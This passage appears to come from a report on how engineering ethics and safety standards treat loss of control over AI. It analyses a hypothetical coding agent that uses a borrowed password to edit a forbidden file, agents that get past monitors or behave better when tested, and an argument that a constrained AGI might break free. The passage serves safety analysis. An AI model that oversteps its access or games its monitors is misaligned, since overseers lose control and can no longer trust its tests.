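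The two aims are compatible for shutdown in most settings. A system can let anyone in charge turn it off and still refuse to help them commit fraud. Modification is harder, because an operator who is free to change the system can remove the refusal. The committee did not explain how a design could satisfy both recommendations.

The rest of the chapter concerns how researchers should treat each other and the public. The committee wanted researchers to share safety research freely across companies and borders, and to be able to raise concerns about their own lab with the wider research community without fear of retribution. The committee was less sure about sharing other results, which could be valuable to a competitor or a government. It also adopted Bostrom's principle that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

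### The 2017 draft and what the public said

The second draft, released in December 2017, grew from eight chapters to 13, according to Explore AI Ethics' *Ethically Aligned Design* (2017), an online outline of the draft. The new chapters covered affective computing (systems that detect or simulate emotion), policy, classical ethics, mixed reality and well-being. The AGI chapter was still the fourth. It was longer, but covered the same four issues under slightly different headings.

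| Issue | Heading in 2016 | Heading in 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Growing capability | Capability is the ability to optimise more complex objective functions with greater autonomy in more domains | Capability is the ability to perform with greater autonomy in more domains |
| Timing | Retrofitting safety into more generally capable systems may be difficult | Designing for safety may be much harder later in the design lifecycle |
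| Research ethics | Ethical and technical problems will become more complex | The same |
| Scale of impact | Comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolutions | Not seen since the Industrial Revolution |

The new headings are closer to ordinary engineering language. Most engineers would agree that dealing with safety early is cheaper, whether they are building a bridge or an AGI. The headings no longer mention objective functions, where the 2016 argument started.

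Other committees dealt with other senses of loss of control. The chapter on autonomous weapons warned that weapons fighting each other could escalate a conflict before people could intervene, which is a failed handover at very high speed. The affective computing committee worried that heavy use of AI could make organisations more brittle by reducing human autonomy and replacing parts of the management chain. This is gradual delegation across a whole organisation, a scale that BS 8611 does not cover.

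The IEEE received more than 200 pages of comments on the first draft and more than 300 on the second. One of the sharpest responses to the first draft came on 12 January 2017 from Artificial General Intelligence Inc., a company with its own research team. The company objected that the draft was spreading fear, since nobody had established that AGI was close. It also said the IEEE had failed to separate research from products, and might slow down science with rules meant for products that put lives at risk, such as driverless cars. Finally, it argued that an AGI forced to serve people might resent it, break free and fight back, so it would be safer to grant such a machine the rights of a person.

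The second objection describes the chapter accurately, since nearly all of its recommendations were for research teams. The committee chose this focus deliberately, because if safety is hard to add later, rules that start with the finished product come too late. Someone who instead thinks engineers can make an AGI safe once they know what it looks like has good reason to side with the company.

The third objection is odder, because the company shared the committee's main worry that a machine smarter than people could escape their control. The company thought the cause would be the machine's resentment of its restrictions, but the committee's argument about subgoals does not involve resentment. If the committee was right, a machine with full legal rights would still have a reason to protect itself and acquire resources, and might find it easier to do so.

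The IEEE's *EADv2 Feedback* collects comments on the second draft from engineers, academics, campaigners, companies and many groups of engineering students at the University of Virginia. One commenter, Nathan Obrien, worried about the same failures as the AGI committee. Obrien's short essay describes a program that learned to play Tetris and, when it was about to lose, paused the game indefinitely. It then discusses Bostrom's "paperclip maximizer", a hypothetical AI that turns Earth and then space over to making paperclips and resists every attempt to stop it. Obrien has the AI unexpectedly set itself this goal, but in Bostrom's version people give it the goal, so the example supports the committee's point about badly specified objectives. Obrien proposed giving machines a form of empathy, so that they would abandon a task rather than harm someone.

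Others thought the draft needed less drama or more practical detail. Karen Rivoire, who had worked in marketing and human resources, wanted an end to imagery of robots taking over, arguing that fear-mongering had not worked for sustainability. Ross Nippoldt, a software test engineer, listed industries where self-regulation had failed and asked for independent third-party checks. This comment was about the whole document, but it also applies to the AGI committee's review boards, because each organisation would set up its own.

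The most detailed of these comments came from Emil Vlad, a professional engineer, who sent 18 numbered points in January 2018. Vlad saw autonomous systems as a kind of automated system and thought engineers should extend their existing safety rules, many of them learned from accidents, to cover them. Responding to what appears to be the AGI chapter's advice to design for safety early, Vlad wrote that this was fine in theory but that companies often failed to do it even with existing systems, usually because managers were under pressure from schedules and costs. Vlad therefore wanted laws that would make companies bear the cost of the accidents and risks they cause.

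Vlad also suggested giving people a manual bypass wherever possible, so that they could override a system in exceptional circumstances and run it in a reduced mode. This is similar to what TS 8200 later called control points. Vlad made an exception for systems whose control algorithms are beyond human capability, since nobody could take over the work by hand. The AGI committee was most concerned about these systems. An operator could still switch one off, but would then have to do without its work.

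Vlad's ideal machine was as ethically neutral as a knife, with values that users could configure, so that as much responsibility as possible would pass to the user. The committee instead wanted good outcomes to depend as little as possible on the operators' virtue. Vlad's approach is workable for a tool that can do limited damage, but much less attractive for a system that could change the world on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

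### The finished edition of 2019

The first edition of the IEEE's *Ethically Aligned Design*, published in 2019, runs to almost 300 pages and has 11 chapters, none of them on AGI. The number of general principles had risen from four in the first draft to five in the second, and it now reached eight:

- human rights
- well-being
- data agency, meaning people's control over their own data
- effectiveness
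- transparency
- accountability
- awareness of misuse
- competence

None of the eight principles requires that people be able to stop or correct a system. The closest is awareness of misuse, which requires creators to guard against "all potential misuses and risks" of a system in operation. Read literally, this covers every hazard, including resistance to shutdown, but it gives an engineer no reason to think of that one. The principles of transparency and accountability would help investigators find out why a system had ignored a command, but only after it had happened.

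In the summary of the edition's legal recommendations, the IEEE did address human control. It asked governments and companies to identify decisions that people should never delegate to autonomous systems, and to adopt rules that ensure effective human control over those decisions. The introduction also lists loss of skills among the possible harms of AI. Both points are relevant to gradual delegation. But the summary treats control as a question of who may decide and who is liable, and assumes that a system will stay within the limits people set.

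In the acknowledgements, the IEEE says that chapters from three committees, on AGI, autonomous weapons and extended reality (formerly mixed reality), are missing "for timing reasons". The cause of the delay was therefore not specific to AGI. The IEEE also thanks the chairs of all three committees. The AGI committee's chairs were Malo Bourgon, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Richard Mallah, of the Future of Life Institute, two nonprofits that work on risks from advanced AI.

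According to the acknowledgements, the three chapters still had to complete their review and gain the IEEE's acceptance before they could appear in *Ethically Aligned Design* or other IEEE publications. The IEEE gave no date. When the first edition came out, the committee's advice on corrigibility was available only in an earlier draft.

None of the three versions was binding, so the omission did not remove any obligation. Even the finished edition carries a notice that its contents do not necessarily reflect the IEEE's official position. But people cite, teach from and build on finished editions, and the IEEE offered this one as a key reference for technologists, educators and policymakers.

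### The 7000 series

From the beginning, the organisers also wanted *Ethically Aligned Design* to lead to technical standards. The first draft named three approved projects: P7000 on dealing with ethical concerns during design, P7001 on transparency and P7002 on data privacy. The letter P marks a project that has not yet become a standard. The series grew to 15 projects, P7000 to P7014, and anyone could join its working groups for free. The IEEE says the drafts and their contributors inspired the whole series.

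| Subject | Projects |
|---|---|
| Design process | P7000, ethical concerns during system design |
| Transparency | P7001, transparency of autonomous systems |
| Personal data | P7002, data privacy; P7004, children's and students' data; P7005, employees' data; P7006, AI agents that manage personal data; P7012, machine-readable privacy terms |
| Bias and facial analysis | P7003, algorithmic bias; P7013, automated facial analysis |
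| Emotion and influence | P7008, nudging; P7014, simulated empathy |
| Well-being | P7010, well-being metrics |
| Shared concepts | P7007, definitions and relations for ethical robotics |
| News | P7011, trustworthiness of news sources |
| Fail-safe design | P7009, fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems |

A third of the projects concern personal data. Only P7009 is mainly about what a system does when something goes wrong. A team could use the P7000 process to raise loss of control as an ethical concern, but, as with BS 8611, only if someone on the team thought of it.

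### IEEE 7009 and fail-safe design

A fail-safe system enters a harmless state when a fault occurs. A lift, for example, has brakes that grip when the cable breaks. IEEE (2024) describes standard 7009 as a technical baseline of methods and tools for developing, implementing and using fail-safe mechanisms in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. The standard is for developers, users and regulators. The IEEE's Reliability Society and Computer Society jointly sponsored it.

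The IEEE approved the project on 15 June 2017, six months after the first draft of *Ethically Aligned Design*. The same week, researchers at Google posted the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. The working group spent more than six years on the draft, which was balloted from November 2023 to March 2024. The IEEE approved the standard on 20 May and published it on 5 July 2024. By then, companies had published frontier safety frameworks.

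Ken Wallace, who chairs the working group, explains in *IEEE Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems* that the group based its requirements partly on an evidence base, a list of published sources that members could consult while reviewing drafts. The current list has 505 entries. About 72% are systematic syntheses of research, 14% are individual empirical studies and 9% are other standards. The rest are summaries and operational sources.

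The group had fewer than the 505 sources now on the list, which has since come to include sources for P7009.1, an extension to the standard. In June 2023, a few months before the ballot, the formal list had 322 entries, although members also knew of some sources that Wallace added later. Wallace also warns that a listed source did not necessarily influence the standard.

Wallace also published the 40 search terms used to find candidates for the list. They include "fail", "harm", "deviat", "recover", "monitor" and "inhibi", most of them cut short to match different endings. The terms "corrigib", "shutdown", "override" and "control" are absent. But a source needed to match only one term, and words as common as "risk" and "safe" would have caught most papers on AGI safety. The list still suggests that the group approached the subject as a matter of detecting errors, diagnosing them and recovering.

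The published scope of 7009 does not name particular failures. Fail-safe design fits path deviation best, but it also suits many failed handovers. For example, a care robot that loses contact with its remote operator can slow down, hold its position and call for help. Even then, it can be hard to say which state is safe. Vlad had raised this problem in a comment on the second draft, using the example of an aircraft's flight management system, which causes accidents if it simply stops and so has to "operate-safe" in some backup mode. A care robot has the same problem when a man is hanging in its sling.

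IEEE 7009 corresponds to the 2016 chapter's second line of defence against a system that resists correction. The committee put boxes, tripwires and monitors in that line and, like 7009, used the word "fail-safes". No project in the series is devoted to the first line, which is to design a system that has no incentive to resist.

The second line can still do a lot. A monitor could compare each of the coding agent's edits with its permissions, end the session if they don't match, and revoke every password the agent has seen. But this agent had no fault in the usual sense, since it was working well and about to pass its test. For the monitor to catch this, someone would have had to decide beforehand that an edit through a borrowed account counts as a failure, and put the monitor somewhere the borrowed password gives no access.

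## What did responsible research and innovation ask engineers to anticipate?

Engineers use a standard like IEEE 7009 when they have a system to build. Responsible research and innovation (RRI) starts years earlier, when a funder is deciding what research to pay for, so it should leave more room for hazards that no existing product has. But several of the scholars who shaped RRI had worked on nanotechnology, where a scare about self-replicating machines had made people wary of distant scenarios.

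### From a definition to four duties

René von Schomberg, a philosopher at the European Commission, gave the best-known definition of RRI in 2011. He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and the rest of society respond to each other, so that research and its products are ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable. A perfectly safe robot would not meet this definition if nobody wanted what it does.

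Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013), in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*, divided responsible innovation into four dimensions: anticipation, reflection (including on researchers' own assumptions and motives), inclusion and responsiveness. EPSRC turned these into four verbs, anticipate, reflect, engage and act, known as AREA. It expected researchers to explore possible effects that might otherwise go undiscussed, not to predict the future. Even supporters of the framework, Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, concede in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation* that "responsible innovation" lacks clarity both as a concept and in practice.

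Responsible research and innovation starts early because of a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but don't know what it will do. By the time they know, companies and users depend on it, and changing it is expensive. The IEEE's AGI committee made a similar point when it warned against adding safety late.

The framework's first big test was in geoengineering. A British project called SPICE planned to fly a balloon on a one-kilometre hose and spray water from it, to help find out whether particles in the upper atmosphere could cool the planet. Although the spray was harmless, the research councils made the flight depend on a review by an independent panel, which asked, among other things, whether the team had thought about future uses and consulted the public. The councils postponed the flight in 2011, and the team cancelled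 it in 2012 after a dispute over a patent application.

This case matters for loss of control because the panel was considering a technology that did not yet exist and might never exist. RRI could therefore accommodate a distant and very large risk. But scientists were already openly discussing cooling the planet, so nobody had to imagine why someone might want to do it. *Towards a Framework for Responsible Innovation* (Owen, 2014) lists three other case studies, on synthetic biology, nanotechnology and finance, and none on robotics.

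### RRI in a robotics project

RoboTIPS, an EPSRC-funded project at Oxford and Bristol, applied responsible innovation to social robots. The researchers assumed that accidents will happen. They developed an "ethical black box", a recorder for a robot's sensor data and decisions, and planned mock accidents in which volunteers would play the people involved. Investigators would then reconstruct events from the recordings and interviews. This covers all four verbs quite well. The team anticipates accidents, questions the idea that good design prevents them, involves outsiders as witnesses, and changes the robot by adding the recorder. The accidents they anticipate are ones in which a robot has hurt someone or failed to help, and people need to know why.

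Winfield, who worked on RoboTIPS, also chaired the IEEE's P7001 project on transparency, which separately considered the needs of users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and the wider public. An elderly user might ask her robot why it had just done something, or what it would do if she fell or said "stop" halfway through a lift. The answers would be useful if they matched the robot's behaviour, which is harder to guarantee for a system that learns.

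SHERPA, a project funded by the EU's Horizon 2020 programme, took a broader approach and looked for practical advice for people who develop or use AI. As part of that work, Ryan and Stahl's *Artificial intelligence ethics guidelines for developers and users* condensed 91 sets of guidelines into 11 principles, from transparency and privacy to dignity and solidarity. The principles cover dozens of narrower issues, none of which is about stopping a system. The closest is "reversibility", but it is listed under justice and fairness, beside remedy and redress, so it presumably concerns unfair decisions about people. A developer using the list would get plenty of help with a biased hiring program but much less with a coding agent that used an employee's password without permission.

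### Robots as tools

The British research councils had taken a position on the nature of robots before they adopted AREA. At a workshop in September 2010, a group of experts drafted five Principles of Robotics for the people who design, sell and use robots, as an alternative to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which govern the robots themselves.

| Principle | What it means for a care robot |
|---|---|
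| Robots are multi-use tools, and nobody should design them solely or primarily to kill or harm people, except for national security | Designers should expect uses they did not plan |
| Humans are the responsible agents, and should design and operate robots to comply with existing law, including privacy | The care agency cannot blame the robot for a fall |
| Robots are products, which designers should make safe and secure | The robot needs the same assurance as other equipment |
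| Robots are manufactured artefacts, and should not deceive vulnerable users | The robot should not pretend to love its owner |
| Someone must be legally responsible for each robot | An injured person can find out whom to sue |

Winfield notes that the standard BS 8611 incorporates these principles. They keep companies from blaming their robots for failures. A company that could say its robot had "decided" to drop a patient would have less reason to build a better one.

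The 2010 principles also omit how a robot should respond to correction. Under Asimov's second law, a robot must obey people unless this would let someone come to harm, and under the third it may protect itself only where this doesn't conflict with obedience or human safety. Together, the two laws amount to a crude rule for shutdown, under which a robot may not resist being switched off merely to preserve itself. The laws were a plot device, and no engineer in 2010 could have programmed them, but the drafters replaced them only with duties for people. If a robot is a tool, the question of how it should respond to correction hardly comes up, because tools don't respond to correction.

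Tony Prescott, a roboticist at Sheffield, criticised this assumption in his 2017 commentary *Robots are not just tools*. He agreed that most robots of the time were little more than tools, but argued that the drafters were too sure about the limits of future robotics. He said machines were coming that would combine properties of tools with psychological capacities previously found only in living things. Others object on moral grounds. *Speculating About Robot Moral Standing* (2021) discusses the philosopher David Gunkel, who argues that ethicists should examine why people find robot rights "unthinkable" instead of accepting that they are.

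Prescott's criticism is more relevant, and accepting it doesn't require giving up the second principle. "Humans are responsible" is about who has to answer for what a machine does, while "robots are tools" sounds like a claim about how machines behave. The first can be true when the second is false, since a company can be fully liable for an AI agent it cannot stop. An engineer who confuses the two claims might conclude that someone is always in control of a machine because someone is always responsible for it.

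### Grey goo

Eric Drexler, an American engineer, popularised the word "nanotechnology" in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He imagined machines that would build things atom by atom, including copies of themselves. If each machine took 1,000 seconds to make a copy, one would become more than 68 billion in ten hours. Machines that could use living things as raw material might turn the world into "grey goo". People would lose control of such machines even if the machines had no intelligence and did not resist, because they would multiply faster than people could destroy them.

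King, Whitaker and Jones write in *Speculative Ethics* that the scenario dominated public perception of the field for years and that Drexler came to regret it. "Researchers resent it and I want to clean up the mess," Drexler said in 2004. That year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that nanoscale manufacturing did not need self-replicating machines, so banning such machines would avoid the danger. Specialists had meanwhile found a more ordinary problem in their own laboratories, the possible toxicity of very small particles.

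Governments worried about public fear of nanotechnology as well as about the technology itself. *Responsibility through Anticipation* (Urueña, 2022) describes how institutions in Europe and the United States, after earlier trouble over genomics, wanted responsible governance partly to keep public support. The sociologist Arie Rip called this worry about public fear "nanophobia-phobia". The funders who paid for work on anticipating nanotechnology's effects therefore had reason to dislike frightening scenarios.

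### How an "if" becomes a "then"

Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher in Darmstadt, gave this wariness its most careful defence. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, was mainly attacking debates about human enhancement, such as whether everyone would have a right to technologies that make people immortal. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone describes a technology that is at best theoretically possible, and says what moral problem would follow *if* it existed.
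2. This conditional statement may well be true, but it tells us nothing about whether the technology will exist.
3. In the course of the discussion the "if" drops out, and people treat the problem as one that is coming and needs attention now.
4. Nobody has stopped to ask whether present evidence makes the condition likely, which is the question that should decide the matter.
5. Ethical attention is scarce, so time spent on the imagined problem is time taken from technologies that are already changing people's lives.
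6. Ethicists should therefore refuse the demand for action and start from present research and present problems.

One of Nordmann's examples concerns ageing. If we could make people immortal, it would be fair to ask whether withholding the treatment was murder. The "foreshortened" version is that anyone who doubts the research today is complicit in murder, however unlikely the research is to succeed. Another example, close to the Principles of Robotics, is that if machines gain ever more agency, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible.

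Nordmann also objected to Nick Bostrom, whom the IEEE's AGI committee later cited. Bostrom had written in 2006 that any scenario for 2050 without human-level AI rested on a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann saw this as moving from "we can't be sure" to "it is equally likely", and compared it to creationists' demand for absolute proof of evolution. That is rather harsh, since Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, which they can do while thinking it improbable.

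Nordmann made an exception for global warming because the evidence came before the demand for action. People first became convinced that the trend was real and then looked for remedies, without assuming any breakthrough in basic science. He also did not object to thought experiments, as long as nobody mistook them for forecasts.

In *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) argued that ethicists, who had once worried about lagging behind nanotechnology, had now got too far ahead of it. Ethicists were debating the privacy of machine-read thoughts while neglecting deep-brain stimulation, which helps people with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and even personalities. Nordmann and Rip asked for "reality checks" on promises and warned that fear of the most futuristic visions could cast a shadow over all current research.

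These checks are hard to carry out. Nordmann mocks a workshop whose participants noted that brain–computer interfaces had sped up from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and suggested they might match natural speech by 2020. In 2023, two American teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, the faster of which is nearly half the speed of conversation. The workshop's participants were too optimistic, but much less so than Nordmann implied. Nordmann was right, though, that reading thoughts is a different and harder problem than decoding attempts to speak, which is what these implants do.

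### Replies to the critique

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008. According to King and colleagues, who mostly side with Nordmann, she argued that we should give ethical thought to speculative future possibilities because some could be very harmful or very beneficial. In her view, we need ethical analysis to find out which, so that we can avoid the harmful ones and pursue the others. She also argued that if ethicists wait until problems are current, scientists will have chosen their direction without them.

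King and colleagues answer that there are infinitely many possibilities, and the argument gives us no way to choose which ones to think about. Roache pointed out that we send rescuers after a child trapped in a cave even when success is very unlikely. But if several children are trapped in different caves and there aren't enough rescuers, it is reasonable to start where the chances are best. King and colleagues also warn against "doomsday arguments", in which any nonzero chance of catastrophe justifies a ban. By that standard we would have to stop all chemistry, since some new compound might destroy the ozone layer.

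This is a good objection to banning things but a weaker one to spending some time on a problem. Roache herself concluded that ethicists should concentrate on what is most valuable, whether or not it is current, and a severe outcome can deserve attention even when it is unlikely. King and colleagues also provide evidence for her side. The Human Genome Project spent 5% of its budget on ethical, legal and social questions, while its director was predicting personalised medicine by 2010. The prediction failed, but King and colleagues say the early work helped people write suitable guidelines and laws.

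Armin Grunwald, a German philosopher of technology, took a middle position in 2010 and in a later book. He accepts speculation about the future as long as people make clear how much anyone knows about it, but he prefers to call it explorative philosophy rather than applied ethics. Applied to loss of control, his position would have meant accepting the AGI committee's chapter as exploration but hesitating to base engineering requirements on it.

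Urueña argues that Nordmann's target was too narrow, because people can use the future to predict, to plan strategically, to explore several possibilities or to examine the assumptions behind other people's visions. RRI scholars mostly want the last of these, and Nordmann's complaints are a reason to do it well. This defence is fair, but it helps explain the gap in RRI's coverage. A scholar trained to ask whose interests a vision serves will respond to a prediction of runaway AI by studying the people making it, which can be worthwhile but doesn't establish whether operators could shut the system down.

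### When the behaviour has already happened

Nordmann later argued in *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation* that it is legitimate to prepare for events that belong to "the world as we know it". Firefighters train for an aircraft crashing into a nuclear power plant, and pilots practise for engine failure in a thunderstorm. These events may never happen to them, but they belong to that world because versions of them have happened before. Nordmann contrasts such preparation with trying to anticipate a future so different that its inhabitants would have different values from ours.

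In 2016, an engineer could reasonably have put resistance to correction in the second category. The AGI committee's argument had the form Nordmann criticised: if a system could plan well enough, it would have a reason to protect itself, so research teams should work on corrigibility now. That changed once AI agents had begun to evade restrictions in practice, as developers reported in 2026. By Nordmann's test, preparing for further evasion is like training firefighters, and the fourth premise of the critique no longer holds for this behaviour.

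It still has some force against the larger claim that such behaviour will lead to permanent loss of control. An agent that borrows a password is a long way from one that nobody can ever switch off. But people can check many of the steps in between, including whether models are gaining the necessary abilities, how often models use those abilities against instructions, and what access companies give them. This resembles the climate case more than the immortality case. The comparison with grey goo is also weaker than it looks, because manufacturers could give up self-replication without losing anything they needed, whereas AI companies are selling the ability to plan and act independently.

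Nordmann's worry about judging future people by our values matters little for a system that resists shutdown, since people today can already say that they want the off switch to work. It matters more for gradual delegation. People who grow up leaving most decisions to machines might not miss the control they never had, and might think we worried too much about preserving it.

Waiting for precedents works for engine failure because pilots survived earlier failures and reported what happened. But if the first large failure of an AI system were irreversible, there would be no second occasion to prepare for. People would have to draw conclusions from smaller incidents, because those would be the only precedents they had.

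### RRI and advanced AI since 2023

Jack Stilgoe, who helped to write the 2013 framework, proposed a "Weizenbaum test" for AI in *Science* in 2023. Named after the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, it would judge AI systems by their public value instead of how well they imitate human intelligence. A year later, Stilgoe recommended citizens' assemblies on AI. The proposals apply RRI's usual concern with purpose and inclusion to much more capable machines. A citizens' assembly could decide how much risk of losing control is acceptable, but engineers would need to tell it how large the risk is.

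Other scholars are still responding to Nordmann's critique. *From Nano to Quantum* (2025) revisits the call for reality checks and considers its lessons for quantum technology. *Ethics Readiness of Technology* (2025) proposes matching the method of ethical analysis to a technology's maturity, because early reflection becomes speculative when people know little about how a technology will develop or be used. This seems sensible for a new material or a medical device, but it is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI model, which can be a mature product with millions of users while its developers are still finding out what it can do.

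## Can the standards' hazard-analysis methods handle loss of control?

Once a team has anticipated a hazard, it has to decide how much the hazard matters and what to do about it. Safety engineers in most industries use roughly the same procedure for this, and it is older than the robot standards of the 2010s. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (1999), which advises people who write safety standards, already covered a product's whole life cycle, including its intended use and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The procedure works well for the care robot but is harder to apply to the coding agent, mainly because it requires estimating how likely the harm is.

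### The procedure, with a care robot

1. Fix the intended use and the foreseeable misuse. The robot lifts one person from a bed to a chair, indoors, with a carer present. A busy carer might also leave the room during a lift, or use the robot to move a wardrobe.
2. List the hazards. The robot could drop the man, crush his arm against the chair or keep moving after someone tells it to stop.
3. Estimate how severe each harm would be and how likely it is. Engineers can run a few thousand lifts with a weighted dummy on a wet floor, and the maker of the brakes has failure records.
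4. Reduce the risk, starting with the design, as ISO 12100 prescribes.
5. Check whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, go back to step 4.

The limit in step 5 can be a number. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of US aviation, where a failure that would prevent a plane from continuing its flight and landing safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable, and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable.

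The engineers need to know that the robot's brakes wear out about as fast as other brakes of the same kind, and that the wet floor in the test hall is as slippery as the one in the bathroom, but they don't need to know exactly what the robot will do.

### The same procedure, with a coding agent

Suppose the software company had gone through the five steps before its agent borrowed an employee's password to edit a forbidden file.

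The intended use is hard to define, because "help engineers write software" excludes very little. Foreseeable misuse is also hard to apply. In the contents list of ISO's draft revision of ISO 12100, it shares a heading with "unintended behaviour of the operator", so the drafters seem to expect the person using the machine to be the one who behaves unexpectedly. Here the agent did so, after an ordinary request from the engineer. The team could work around this by treating the agent as another operator who might take a shortcut.

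The team can easily list the hazard "agent uses a password that nobody gave it" once somebody has thought of it. Severity is harder to judge, since the same act could change one settings file or wipe a customer database, depending on which password the agent finds. ISO 12100 would not help, because its scope excludes harm to property (ISO, 2010). Still, the team could assume the worst plausible case and continue the analysis.

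The procedure fails at the step of estimating probability, because nobody has failure records for an agent like this. Ziosi and colleagues note that the lack of relevant historical data makes loss of control hard to measure. Testing is the obvious substitute for such data, though it can rule out less than one might hope.

Suppose testers run the agent 10,000 times and it never uses a forbidden password. If the true rate were *p* per run, the chance of seeing no events would be (1 − *p*)^10,000. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%, which is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs, or 3 in 10,000. If customers run the agent a million times a day, the tests have not ruled out 300 events a day. Lowering the bound to one event a day would take 3 million runs without an event. Showing by testing alone that a plane meets the aviation limit would take 3 billion flight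 hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single plane, so aircraft makers have to argue from the reliability of the parts and how they fit together.

The bound also assumes that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. This can be false simply because tests miss rare situations. If only one task in 50,000 puts a working password within the agent's reach, 10,000 test runs will probably not include such a task, while a million daily runs will include about 20. Testers can correct for this by planting passwords in the logs and watching what the agent does. But if the agent can recognise a test and behaves better in one, more tests of the same kind won't help.

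Standards writers have dealt with unquantifiable risks before. Guidance on medical devices from ISO (2020) has a clause on "risks for which probability cannot be estimated". It also separates random faults, such as a part wearing out, from systematic ones, such as a software bug that appears whenever the same conditions recur. Without a probability, analysts can judge a risk by its severity alone. This is reasonable for a drug pump, where a simple hardware limit on the dose can prevent the worst outcome. It is much less useful for a permanent loss of control, which is so severe that this approach would rule out every system that might conceivably cause it.

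There are more data on minor events. Carlucci and colleagues cite a report by OpenAI that monitoring of its internal coding agents produced about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts in five months. A company could use such counts to estimate how often its agents get around restrictions and whether a new safeguard makes a difference. It could not use them to estimate how often such an event would escalate into an irreversible one, because none has so far.

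Without a probability, the team cannot compare the risk with a numerical limit in step 5. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which tie safeguards to what a model can do.

### Two safeguards with a shared weakness

The team might still go ahead with step 4 and add safeguards until the remaining risk looks negligible. Estimating that risk usually involves multiplying probabilities, which is only correct if the safeguards fail independently.

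A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. Two identical monitors each miss 1% of forbidden edits. If their failures are independent, both miss the same edit 0.01% of the time. If instead a tenth of each monitor's failures come from a shared cause, such as a flaw in their common code, that cause alone makes both miss the same edit 0.1% of the time. Their remaining failures, 0.9% for each monitor, coincide another 0.0081% of the time. The total is about 0.11%, eleven times the first estimate, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause.

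Engineers have learned this from accidents. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes an aircraft battery whose manufacturer expected cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours. Two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013. The aircraft had a system to remove smoke if a battery malfunctioned, but the malfunction also shut down the unit that powered that system.

An AI agent that can affect both monitors is also a shared cause of failure. If the borrowed password gives it access to the monitors' settings, the second monitor adds almost no protection. If the agent is looking for a way past the monitors, even the 1% figure is unreliable, because testers measured it when nothing was trying to make the monitors fail. This problem doesn't arise with a brake, whose failure rate doesn't depend on what the robot is trying to achieve.

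### When every part works

Two of the standard tools for finding hazards and estimating their probability start from failures. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list the parts of a system and record how and why each could fail, what the effects would be, and which controls are in place. To build a fault tree, they start from an unwanted event and work back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. For example, the care robot keeps moving after a stop command if the emergency stop fails and either the signal is lost or the main brake fails. From the probability of each cause, they can calculate the probability of the unwanted event.

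An FMEA table for the coding agent would list almost no failures, because the permission system accepted a valid password, the agent finished its task and the test passed. A fault tree could include "agent uses a borrowed password" as a cause, but someone would first have to think of it and then supply the missing probability.

Accidents in which nothing broke happened before AI agents existed. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander in 1999. In Leveson and Thomas's account, the sensors on its legs produced false signals as the legs unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but the software requirements didn't mention it, so the software registered a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. Slides from INCOSE, a society of systems engineers, call this kind of scenario "unsafe but not unreliable".

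Another of the handbook's examples is closer to the coding agent, because software served the goal it had been given in a way the person in charge had not authorised. During a planned test, a US Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at the aircraft in front. The designers had programmed the software to substitute another missile if the chosen one was badly placed. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the software fired a live missile instead.

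Leveson and Thomas argue that older methods such as FMEA and fault trees rely on assumptions that suited electromechanical machines. The methods assume that parts work independently, without feedback loops, and behave the same alone as they do in the whole system. An AI agent violates the last assumption because its behaviour depends on what it can read and which tools it has. A developer who tested the model without giving it access to old logs could not have seen it borrow a password.

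### Starting from control

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for systems like these. It treats safety as a matter of control. A controller, which can be a person, a team or a program, has to keep a process within safe limits, and accidents can happen when it fails to, even if no part has broken. An analysis has four steps, which for the coding agent might go as follows.

The analysts first name the losses they want to avoid, such as the company losing control of its own code. They then identify hazards. Unlike the robot standards, STPA defines a hazard as a state of the system that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions, such as "the agent has access that its task doesn't require". The analysts don't have to estimate how likely the worst case is. They invert the hazard to get a constraint, in this case that the agent must have only the access its task requires.

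Second, the analysts draw the control structure. The engineer gives the agent instructions and can revoke its access, the agent edits the code, and reports go back up the structure. Each controller acts on a *process model*, meaning its beliefs about the state of whatever it controls. *STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2024) shows that the Mars lander's process model wrongly had the spacecraft already on the ground.

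Third, the analysts go through every control action and consider four ways in which it could be unsafe.

| Type of unsafe action | Example: the engineer revokes the agent's access |
|---|---|
| Not taken when needed | The agent edits a forbidden file and keeps its access |
| Taken when it causes harm | The agent is halfway through a database update, and the data end up corrupted |
| Wrong time or order | The agent has already copied the password into a script |
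| Stopped too soon or kept up too long | The engineer restores access before anyone has checked the agent's other changes |

Finally, they work out why each unsafe action might happen. For example, the engineer may have cancelled every permission on the official list and believed there were no others. The tests in TS 8200 leave the same gap. Carlucci and colleagues have a constraint for cases where an agent has used excess permissions and caused losses. The company must also revoke any credentials the agent obtained with those permissions, remove accounts it created and restore the settings it changed.

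Leveson and Thomas say that in every comparison so far, STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more, at a lower cost. They wrote the method's handbook, so their claim calls for some caution. But the case for trying STPA on AI agents doesn't depend on that claim, because the older methods reveal so little about a system in which no component fails.

### Trials on AI agents

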